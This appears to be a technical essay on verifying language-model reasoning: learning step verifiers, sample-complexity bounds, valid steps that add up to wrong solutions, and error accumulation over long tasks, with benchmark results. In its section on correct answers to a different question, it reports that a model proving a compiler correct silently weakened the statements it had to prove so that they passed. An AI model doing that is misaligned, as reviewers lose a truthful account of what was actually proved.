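Most responses are in ordinary language, so developers often train step verifiers from examples instead. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how many examples this takes. Their verifier is a function h that receives the problem and the first t steps, and returns YES if step t is a legitimate inference from the problem and the earlier steps. They run h on every prefix of a response. The verifier accepts the response if every output is YES, and otherwise the first NO marks the first error. It does not matter what h returns after a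 real error.

The learner starts with a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It receives responses drawn at random from a fixed source, each with its first error marked, and picks any candidate that agrees with all the marks. On a new response, the chosen verifier counts as wrong if it rejects a correct step before the first error or misses the first error. Even one such mistake in a hundred steps makes the verifier wrong on the whole response, so the guarantee applies to whole responses rather than individual steps.

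For an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

labelled responses, where |H| is the number of candidates. The proof is short. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate survives is at most |H| times that, and this equals δ for the m above.

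A developer choosing a verifier from ten language models, with at most 5% error and 95% confidence, needs at most 106 labelled responses. For 1,000 models, 199 are enough. These numbers do not depend on the length of the responses.

When H is infinite, the bound grows slowly with the length of the responses. It also depends on the *VC dimension* d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. The number of responses needed is at most on the order of (1/ε)(d log T + log(1/δ)), where T is the largest number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 triples log T. This factor appears because m responses contain up to mT prefixes, which the candidates can label in at most (emT/d)ᵈ different ways, where e is about 2.718.

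These results hold only while responses come from the same source as the training examples. If the verifier rejects step 7, a model can keep trying new versions of that step until one passes. The accepted response is then no longer typical of the training examples. Balcan and colleagues therefore study a stronger goal, in which the verifier must reject every faulty response to most problems, however the model produced it.

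How hard this is depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. The formula above still applies if there are only a few, the learner sees all of them, and the set of possible steps is finite. If there are many and the learner sees one at random for each problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to |H|. In the worst case, each of 1,000 candidates rejects its own small group of responses and accepts everything else, so a correct example rules out only one candidate. After 250 examples, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions still has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting faulty ones.

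When each problem comes with a few known solutions, the strictest version of this goal also changes what a step verdict means, because the verifier accepts a step only if it continues one of those solutions. It therefore rejects valid steps that don't lead to a solution, as well as valid proofs that aren't among the known solutions.

### Accepting too much or rejecting too much

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a fixed source of responses. Responses arrive one at a time, in any order, and may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. For each one, the verifier predicts where the first error is, if there is one, and an expert then reveals the correct verdict. Predicting the error too late is a *soundness mistake*, and predicting it too early is a *completeness mistake*. In the bakery solution, where the error is in step 3, naming step 5 or finding no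 error is a soundness mistake, while naming step 2 is a completeness mistake. Soundness mistakes are often worse because the model goes on to build on the error, whereas after a completeness mistake it can usually try again.

If a verifier is allowed to make both soundness and completeness mistakes, it can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates, so 1,000 candidates lead to at most 9 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate does. Each completeness mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so 1,000 candidates can lead to 999 completeness mistakes.

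Allowing even one soundness mistake helps enormously. With a budget of k soundness mistakes, the total need not exceed the largest m for which C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 1,000 candidates this gives:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper bound on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 8 or more | 9 |

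Some sets of candidates allow much better totals than these bounds. The paper defines the *soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension*, which gives the best achievable total for any set and budget.

A verifier with few mistakes can also make a weak model reliable. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step after any correct prefix. Its chance of writing 20 correct steps is about one in a million. If the model gets up to 16 attempts at each step and a perfect verifier checks each attempt, the model will almost always finish. With a learned verifier, the combined system sometimes returns a wrong response and sometimes returns "I don't know". The bound on wrong responses depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, and if the verifier makes none, the system never returns a wrong response.

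The verifier has to learn from responses that its own verdicts helped produce. If it trains only on records of the model working with a perfect verifier, its training data won't include what the model does after a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step. The paper constructs a case in which this omission leads to many more soundness mistakes for the same amount of training.

### What these guarantees take for granted

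The main bounds assume that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect. Existing verifiers are far from perfect. GPT-4.1, for example, fails to reject most of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. Without a perfect candidate, the 2025 paper proves only that the error rate will be close to the best candidate's, and the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The bounds also assume correct labels, but labels from rollouts are often wrong.

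The bounds are too loose to be useful for a whole neural network. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so ln |H| is about 78 billion. For 5% error, the formula gives about 1.6 trillion labelled responses. Far fewer may well be enough in practice, but this theorem does not prove that.

Finally, neither paper's basic definition requires a response to reach an answer, so a verifier could accept the two calculations of response B and still satisfy either definition. The results on improving a weak model also assume that the model can extend any correct prefix it writes to a complete correct solution, so in practice the expert has to judge progress as well as validity.

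A learned verifier can include the missing condition when the task has a clear goal. In one puzzle from *Verify to Amplify*, a farmer must carry items across a river without leaving certain items together unattended. The verifier checks that everything starts on the left bank, that each crossing is allowed, and that everything ends on the right bank. It learns the rules by accepting only crossings that the problem lists or that an expert has already approved. It never makes a soundness mistake, and it makes at most one completeness mistake for each permitted crossing.

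## How valid steps can add up to a wrong solution

A response can break one of the conditions in the induction argument in at least six ways without containing a line that looks wrong. In each example below, the written steps pass a reasonable local check but the solution is wrong. The general reason, given by Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, is that supervision of single steps ignores errors that lie across steps.

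### A proof that skips a case

Suppose the problem is to find every real number x for which x² = 4x, and a model writes:

1. Suppose x is positive. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 4.
2. Suppose x is negative. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 4, which is not negative, so there is no negative solution.
3. Answer: 4.

The correct solutions are 0 and 4. The first two steps are valid because x is nonzero in both cases, so dividing by it is allowed. The response fails the coverage condition because it never considers x = 0. Checking the two divisions more carefully would not reveal the missing case. A verifier has to list the cases the response considered and check whether they include every real number.

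The grading guide for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, warns about this kind of failure, including missing edge cases and proofs that treat a few specific cases and then draw a general conclusion. It also occurs in more advanced work. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a model used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The last two gaps in the main proof depended on the assumption that certain variables could never coincide. They can, so the proof needed another case, which the model then supplied. The model had marked each gap with a placeholder, so a reviewer knew where to look, whereas the response about x² = 4x has nothing to mark its gap.

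### A correct answer to a different question

An exercise in a number theory book is to decide whether there are whole numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. A model answers yes, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The arithmetic is right, but the answer is wrong, because the book's preface defines whole numbers as positive, and no positive whole numbers satisfy the equation.

The response fails the condition that its premises state the problem faithfully. None of its lines contain evidence of the misstatement, so a verifier would need to see the preface, or at least suspect that a well-known problem should not be this easy.

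Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, had this trouble on a large scale and had not expected it. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier reduced the responses to 212 candidates, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

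| Verdict | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 |

About four in five of the technically correct solutions answered the wrong question, often a trivial one. Usually, Aletheia had not been given the website's conventions for technical terms and used another legitimate meaning of one. In other cases, the website had omitted or miscopied part of the problem. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied a paper by Erdős, but his own wording was flawed. Deciding whether solutions addressed the intended problem, and whether someone had already published them, took the team longer than any other stage. The team adds that formal verification cannot help with either task.

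Sometimes nobody has settled what the intended problem is. An AI system's proof for Erdős problem 728, which appeared in January 2026, resolved only one reading of the website's vague wording. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), forum participants then identified the version they took to be the real problem, and the argument was extended to cover it.

A model can also change the question. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* reports that the most worrying behaviour was the model silently altering the statements it had to prove so that they became easier. Rocq accepts a valid proof of a weaker statement. This error is easier to catch than the misread preface, though, because a reviewer can compare the altered statement with the original.

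### A symbol that changes its meaning

Is the sum of two even numbers a and b always a multiple of 4? A model writes:

1. Since a is even, a = 2k for some whole number k.
2. Since b is even, b = 2k for some whole number k.
3. Adding these gives a + b = 4k, so a + b is always a multiple of 4.

But 2 + 4 = 6. Lines 1 and 2 are true, and the algebra in line 3 is right if k is the same number in both. With a = 2 and b = 4, k is 1 in line 1 and 2 in line 2. Line 3 relies on the unstated premise that these two values are equal, which violates the condition that the checker can see every premise a step uses.

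To notice the error, a verifier has to compare the two places where k is defined. This is easy in a three-line proof, but a long proof may need a verifier that reads the whole document, like the one in *Stellar Colosseum*.

### Legal moves that go nowhere

Suppose a model has to measure out exactly 4 litres using a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap. It fills the large jug, pours from it into the small one until that is full, empties the small one, and pours the remaining 2 litres into it. The model could now finish in two moves by filling the large jug and topping up the small one from it, which would take 1 litre and leave 4. Instead it empties both jugs, repeats the same moves and stops. Every move is legal, but neither jug ends up holding 4 litres. A verifier needs the jugs' final contents to detect this failure, and also their earlier contents to detect the repetition.

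Puzzles with constraints have a less visible version of this problem. Ann, Ben and Cal each own a different pet, either a cat, a dog or a fish. Neither Ann nor Ben owns the dog, and Ben does not own the fish. A model makes two entries:

1. Cal owns the fish.
2. Ann owns the cat.

Neither entry breaks a clue or gives one pet to two people, so a checker that tests only for those faults accepts both. Ben is then left with the dog, which the clues forbid. The first entry was the mistake, because only Cal can own the dog. That entry was consistent with the clues but did not follow from them, so the condition that failed is exact checking. To reject the entry when it is made, a verifier has to look ahead and check who could still own the dog.

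*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the same pattern in models' reasoning. A step can look plausible until its consequences appear later, so a problem may begin before the step where it shows. In this example, the problem shows at Ben's pet but began at Cal's.

### What SymStep found about checking and guidance

Experiments with *SymStep*, published in July 2026, measure how much step checking helps a model solve such puzzles. The model makes one claim per turn, for instance that Alice's pet is the cat. A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. It rejects a claim if the table already rules out the value or if the claim would leave someone with no possible value, and it returns the reason to the model. Otherwise it accepts the claim, crosses the value out for everyone else and fills in any cell that has only one value left.

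A second version adds guidance. After each accepted claim, the program shows the model the open cell with the fewest remaining values and lists those values. For example, it might show that Blake drinks either coffee or juice.

The program checks only that a claim is consistent with the claims it has already accepted, so it can accept an invented one. For example, "Cal owns the fish" could pass if the model entered it before the clues about the dog.

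The main results are for Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic:

| Problems | Solved with checking alone | Solved with checking and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Six core grid puzzles, three runs each | 13 of 18 (72%) | 18 of 18 |
| All 14 of the paper's own grid puzzles | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Puzzles from the public collection ZebraLogicBench | 28 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Scheduling puzzles | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
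| Algebra questions | 23 of 35 | 31 of 35 |

On the six core puzzles, the failures under checking alone were deadlocks. The model rarely made an inconsistent claim for the checker to reject, but it went in circles because it couldn't identify which cell to work on next. In a third condition, the model received the hints but wasn't told about contradictions, and it solved all 18, compared with none when it had neither aid.

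The hints can supply answers as well as direction, since two hints in the paper's sample transcript list only one remaining value. Haiku's score of zero for unaided reasoning is also doubtful. It scored zero even on puzzles with two houses, and the paper traces similar zeros for Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, to software that failed to read its answers. The comparison between the two SymStep versions does not have this problem, because both take the solution from the program's table.

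Hints did not always help. On two scheduling puzzles, they led the model away from a natural order that it followed successfully without them, although six puzzles are too few to establish a difference. Sonnet solved nine of ten grid puzzles both with and without hints, so a stronger model may need fewer of them.

### Allowed choices that are not the best

Suppose the task is to pay exactly 6 with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A model always takes the largest coin that fits, so it takes a 4, a 1 and another 1, and answers "three coins". No coin exceeds the amount still owed, and the total is right. But two coins are enough, because 3 + 3 = 6.

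This is another failure of coverage. The steps show that three coins can make 6, but no step addresses the question's other requirement, that fewer coins cannot. The model applied its rule without error. With British coins the same rule always gives the fewest coins, so a checker used to those might approve both the rule and each application of it.

One way to find the bad step is to work out the fewest coins for every smaller amount. If f(n) is the fewest coins that make n, then f(0) = 0 and

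f(n) = 1 + the smallest value of f(n − c), over all coins c no larger than n.

| Amount | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest coins | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Starting with the 4 leaves 2, which takes two more coins, for a total of three. Starting with a 3 leaves 3, which takes only one more, so the first coin was the mistake. But anyone who has this table has already solved the problem. A verifier can reject the three-coin answer without the table by finding a single two-coin payment, but to accept a two-coin answer, it has to rule out paying with one coin.

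### Program parts that fail together

A car park's software has two functions. The first takes the times of arrival and departure and returns the length of the stay in minutes. The second takes the length of a stay in hours and returns the charge at £2 an hour. Both pass their tests. The first returns 120 for a stay from 9:00 to 11:00, and the second returns £6 for an input of 3. When the programmer connects them, a two-hour stay costs £240, because the second function treats 120 minutes as 120 hours.

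Each test assumes its own unit, so neither checks the premise that matters. A verifier has to read the two functions together or run them together on one real stay. Programmers call the second approach integration testing. Unit tests often use stand-ins for the other code a component depends on, and *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) points out that such tests never exercise the real interactions. In its example, a program that writes XML files must set a name before it starts writing, or it crashes. A stand-in has no such requirement, so a test that uses one can pass without setting the name.

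*All Green, Still Broken* (2026) shows how much passing tests can miss in a study of an application that helps people look for rented homes. The application's 1,553 automated tests passed on every change. Yet of the 252 code changes that fixed bugs, 110 (44%) concerned boundaries that the component tests never checked, such as the one between the original market and a second with another currency and language. Six of those defects reached users. The study covers one application, and the 44% is a share of the bugs that developers found and fixed, not a rate at which tested software fails.

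Programmers can make the hidden premises explicit by giving each function a contract, which consists of a *precondition* that its input must meet and a *postcondition* that its output is guaranteed to meet. If one function guarantees a result of at least 0 and the next requires at least 1, both contracts may look sensible, but the first function can return a 0 that the second does not accept. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, asked models to write contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On earlier collections of single functions, more than 58% of the models' programs had passed verification. When the team chained two to five functions, the best model passed on 2% of programs, even with eight attempts at each.

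Xu and colleagues explain that a slightly weak postcondition early in the chain was enough to make the rest fail. The chained programs also needed more annotations than the single functions, so the drop from 58% to 2% is not due to composition alone. The models in the first version of the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well over a year old.

Dividing work between AI agents creates the same kind of boundary. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents a different feature to add to the same code, let them exchange messages, then merged their work and ran the tests for both features. The features were always compatible, because the team had written a joint solution that passed every test. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, a rate around 50% lower than that of one agent building both features. Some of these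 failures may be ordinary bugs in one agent's half, so the result does not show how often two working halves fail together. But ordinary difficulty does not explain the gap, because the single agent had to build the same two features.

### Is a missing inference a wrong step?

The same objection applies to all these examples. A response that gives 4 as the complete answer to x² = 4x implies that there are no other solutions. Nothing in the response supports this claim, so the claim is a wrong step, and not all the steps were valid. The induction argument supports this objection, because under it a conclusion can be false only if a premise was false or a step failed. On this view, the steps in each example all seem valid only because the conclusion was not counted as a step.

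Some graders already work this way. Pandit and colleagues give credit for "X follows from Y" only if the response has justified Y. The all-steps rule of Guo and colleagues is also much easier to defend if the conclusion counts as a step.

We can test the objection by adding the line "This answers the question" to the end of every example. The line is false each time, so every wrong solution now contains a wrong step, as the objection predicts, but checking that line is the harder part.

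| Example | What the added line takes for granted | What a checker needs in order to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| x² = 4x | The cases cover every real number | All the cases, side by side |
| Sum of two cubes | The book allows zero | The book's preface |
| Two even numbers | k is the same number throughout | Both lines that introduce k |
| Jugs | One jug holds 4 litres | Every move, or a record of the final contents |
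| Pets | Everyone can have a permitted pet | All the entries and all the clues |
| Coins | Fewer than three coins cannot make 6 | The whole list of coins, and a payment that the response never mentions |
| Car park | Both functions use the same unit | Both functions, or a run of the two together |

The objection is logically correct. Two of the examples do not need the extra line, because an exact checker would already reject line 3 of the even-number proof and the first entry in the pet puzzle. But the objection does not justify checking steps one at a time. The added line has the whole response as its premise, so judging it properly means judging the whole response, even if the result is called a step verdict. Calling it a step verdict also makes the failure look small, because a response with 19 valid steps and a false "this answers the question" still has 95% of its steps correct.

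Defenders of step checking can ask for steps to be written in more detail. If the first response had stated that every real number is either positive or negative, a checker could have rejected that line without reading anything else, since zero is neither. If the model had listed every pair of coins, it would have found 3 + 3. If it had written down the jugs' contents after each move, the last line alone would have shown whether it had reached 4 litres. Each line would then have recorded the current state, much as each row of the Cook–Levin table contains all the information needed for the next row.

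Spelling things out does make checks local again, and proof assistants depend on it. But someone must still know which claims a solution has to establish, and must compare the question with everything the response establishes to see whether any are missing. More detail would not have helped with the cubes, because a checker who had not read the preface would still accept "Zero is a whole number."

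### How often sound steps miss the question

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure in three models. Each model received 866 questions that require several facts, along with all the evidence needed to answer them, and people labelled the 2,598 responses. A response is *locally sound* (L = 1) if the evidence and earlier steps support every substantive step. It is *aligned* (A = 1) if the reasoning pursues what the question asks for, and *closed* (C = 1) if the reasoning establishes the submitted answer. The failure is a locally sound response that is either not aligned or not closed, or both (L = 1 and A × C = 0).

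Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly found that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960. It noted which of them was born earlier, but then answered *Please Give*.

There were 145 such failures, or 7.0% of the locally sound responses. They made up 46.3% of the responses that were not both aligned and closed, so nearly half of those had no unsupported step for a checker to find. In 69 of the 145, the reasoning established the right answer but the model submitted a different one. In 51, the reasoning addressed something other than the question, and in 25 it ended before it was complete.

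Chu's team did not count the submitted answer as a step. If they had, each of the 69 and the 25 would contain a wrong step, as the objection requires. The other 51 would contain one only if a further line were added claiming that the reasoning fits the question.

Tools that compare claims with the evidence mostly missed these failures. With thresholds set so that each tool passed at least 95% of the reliable responses, the best of three caught 11.0% of the 145 failures, but 40.8% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. Two other judges read the reasoning as a whole, without seeing the evidence. One compared the question with the reasoning and caught 66.7% of the responses that pursued the wrong target. The other compared the reasoning with the answer and caught 56.5% of the responses that submitted a different answer from the one they had established.

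## How errors accumulate over a long solution

Even when correct steps guarantee a correct solution, a long solution needs many of them, so a small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of failure overall. Errors by the verifier that checks the steps can accumulate in the same way.

### The chance that every step is right

Suppose a solution has n necessary steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. If p is 99%, this chance is about 90% over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and 0.004% over 1,000.

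Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p.

For p = 99% and s = 50%, n is 68.97. The model's chance of success is just above half at 68 steps and falls below half at 69.

| Accuracy per step | Longest task with at least 50% success | Longest task with at least 90% success |
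|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,053 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so making a tenth as many errors allows tasks about ten times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is that a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, although it has a large effect on long tasks.

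The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. The independence assumption has a large effect on the result. Suppose 99% of all steps are right in a large set of 100-step solutions. If every solution contains exactly one wrong step, none is fully correct, but if all the wrong steps fall in 1% of the solutions, the other 99% are fully correct. The figure of 37% comes entirely from assuming independence.

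*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more general formula, (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ), where λₜ is the chance that a task first fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. Under this formula, the risk can depend on what has already happened, and a mistake that the model repairs in time need not count as a failure.

### How step accuracy changes during a task

Sinha's team tested whether p is constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

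All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The team also tested local validity by checking whether each update was right given the model's own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this test fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of errors in the history rose, an effect the team calls *self-conditioning*. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

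Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in one reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Both models are now old, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most long tasks.

Assuming that steps fail independently can also underestimate how often a long solution succeeds. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on chains of dependent subtasks that use software services. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the subtasks when it attempted them separately, which under independence predicts success on about 35% of 20-part chains. It succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checks only the end of the chain and the earlier results that later work depends on. The paper attributes the rest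 to genuine competence. The formula pⁿ is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a forecast.

### The verifier's errors also accumulate

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers create step-level signals instead. But a verifier that checks 100 steps can make a mistake on each one.

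The verifier accepts a response only if it accepts every step. If it has a false alarm rate a, the chance of rejecting a correct step, and its errors are independent, it accepts a correct response of n steps with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it rejects 63% of correct 100-step responses. To reject no more than 5% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%.

A response with m wrong steps passes with probability bᵐ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. If only one step is wrong, missing it lets the response through unless the verifier raises a false alarm on another step. If several are wrong, the verifier can miss most of them and still reject the response, because flagging one step is enough.

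The same verifier can be more or less accurate on responses than on steps, depending on how many wrong steps the wrong responses contain. Suppose it accepts 98% of correct steps and rejects 60% of wrong ones, for an average accuracy of 79%. If its errors are independent and it accepts a response only when it accepts every step, it accepts 82% of correct ten-step responses. If wrong ten-step responses each contain four wrong steps, it rejects 98% of them, and its average accuracy on responses is 90%. If they each contain one wrong step, it rejects only 67%, and the average is 74%.

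A verifier can also be less accurate on longer solutions. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested verifiers on records of agents using tools. On the longest quarter of the records, accuracy at judging steps was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower, depending on the verifier, and accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower.

### Step and response scores in Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify*, published in October 2025, reports step-level and response-level scores for the same verifiers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and Pandit and colleagues kept 200 responses containing 1,860 steps. Annotators took 90 minutes on average to grade a response, and every response then went through three rounds of review.

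The annotators marked 58% of the steps correct. If errors were independent, fewer than 1% of nine-step responses (about the average length) would be fully correct. The published scores imply that 42 of the 200 responses (21%) were fully correct, so errors were heavily concentrated in some responses. One cause is the annotation rule that any step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. The models also differed. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 responses were fully correct, compared with 38 of the 128 from the other two models.

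The 158 wrong responses contained about five wrong steps each, so verifiers usually had several chances to reject them. Of the 29 verifiers, 28 had a higher average on responses than on steps. These are the seven with the best averages on steps:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Step average (rank) | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected | Response average (rank) |
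|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86.5% (1) | 86% | 94% | 89.7% (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83.4% (2) | 81% | 91% | 85.7% (2) |
| GPT-5-Mini | 95% | 67% | 81.1% (3) | 81% | 83% | 81.9% (7) |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 78.7% (4) | 90% | 76% | 83.2% (6) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 78.1% (5) | 88% | 80% | 83.9% (4) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 75.2% (6) | 90% | 77% | 83.8% (5) |
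| o4-Mini | 98% | 52% | 74.9% (7) | 98% | 70% | 83.9% (3) |

GPT-5-Mini and o4-Mini swapped places, each moving four ranks. GPT-5-Mini caught more of the wrong steps but raised more false alarms, and it accepted only 34 of the 42 correct responses, while o4-Mini accepted 41. With so few correct responses, a single verdict can move a verifier's average by 1.2 points, so the exact order from third to seventh means little. It is clearer that GPT-5-Mini's six-point lead on steps did not carry over to responses. The reversal between the reward models UniversalPRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rests on even less data. Their scores imply that the test had only 18 correct responses, of which UniversalPRM accepted 5 and the Qwen model 10.

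The verifiers' errors were not independent. GPT-4.1 rejected 14% of wrong steps, so with five independent chances per response it would have rejected about 53% of wrong responses, but it rejected only 20%. A likely reason is that many wrong steps build on an earlier mistake, and a verifier that has accepted the mistake tends to accept the steps that follow from it. False alarms were also concentrated in certain responses. If GPT-5's false alarms on steps were independent, it would have accepted 59% of correct nine-step responses, but it accepted 86% of the correct responses.

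A verifier can also reject a wrong response but misidentify its first error. GPT-5's step verdicts led it to reject 94% of wrong responses, but the scores imply that the first step it rejected was the real first error in only 68%. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts naming the wrong step as a separate kind of mistake. This mistake matters a great deal to someone who uses the verdict to repair a solution or to train a model on its steps, though little to someone who only wants to discard bad solutions.

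Because Pandit's team counts a response as correct if all its steps are, no response in the benchmark can have only correct steps and still be wrong. Under the guidelines, annotators mark the last step when a proof misses a case, since there is no concrete step to mark. This is a reasonable way to grade, but it gives an omission the same label as a false line, so readers can't tell from the step labels alone how often each occurs. The verifiers' response verdicts come from their step verdicts in the same way. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) instead has verifiers judge each whole proof in the benchmark directly.

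Later results on the step task show little progress. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored a harmonic mean of 85.3 with the original instructions, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With the paper's own instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9.

More reasoning helped some of the original verifiers. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased its harmonic mean from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick sets of verdicts from gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Pandit's team suggests that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so several rushed checks cannot replace a careful one. Correlated errors would also make voting less useful, since another vote doesn't help if the verifier misses the same mistake every time.

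### Voting on each of a million steps

Voting can work extremely well under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing.

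The team used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position. For each step, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The wrong answer now ends k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

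1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting all s steps right. For the 20-disk puzzle:

| Accuracy per vote | First answer only (k = 1) | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0% | about 0% | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | about 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The vote lead the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, raising the lead by one vote is enough for a task about a thousand times as long. Meyerson's team chose a lead of 3 and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model for its time. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

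The method counts two votes as the same only if they match exactly, so it needs steps with a single correct answer. The strategy in the prompt leaves one right move in each position, so correct votes agree. In a proof, two correct next lines may use different words or even pursue different ideas, so correct votes would be split among different answers. Asking for several moves in each call causes a similar problem, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves.

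Each answer also has to contain everything the next call needs. In the Towers of Hanoi, the positions of the disks are enough, just as one row of the Cook–Levin table is enough to work out the next, so the model doesn't have to read a long history that might contain errors. Sinha's team likewise found that models kept accurate totals for longer when they could see only the last few turns.

The errors must be only weakly correlated. The right answer has to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, so a high average accuracy is not enough. More voting makes failure more likely at a step where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time at a single step out of the million, that answer wins with probability 23% when k is 3 and under 2% when k is 10.

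Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the model's errors were independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1-mini got no position wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, when software tried to repair badly formatted answers, many more positions received two wrong votes than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The team therefore discarded badly formatted answers and answers longer than 750 tokens, since both tended to come from confused reasoning. This reduced the correlation, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

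The researchers supplied a plan and tested whether models could carry it out. Voting would have helped the models follow a bad plan just as accurately. Even when the plan is known, splitting a task into single steps has limits. *LEAD* (2026) found that strict decomposition failed beyond size 11 on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, while its own method let the model o4-mini solve the puzzle up to size 13.

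### A false claim that nobody can find

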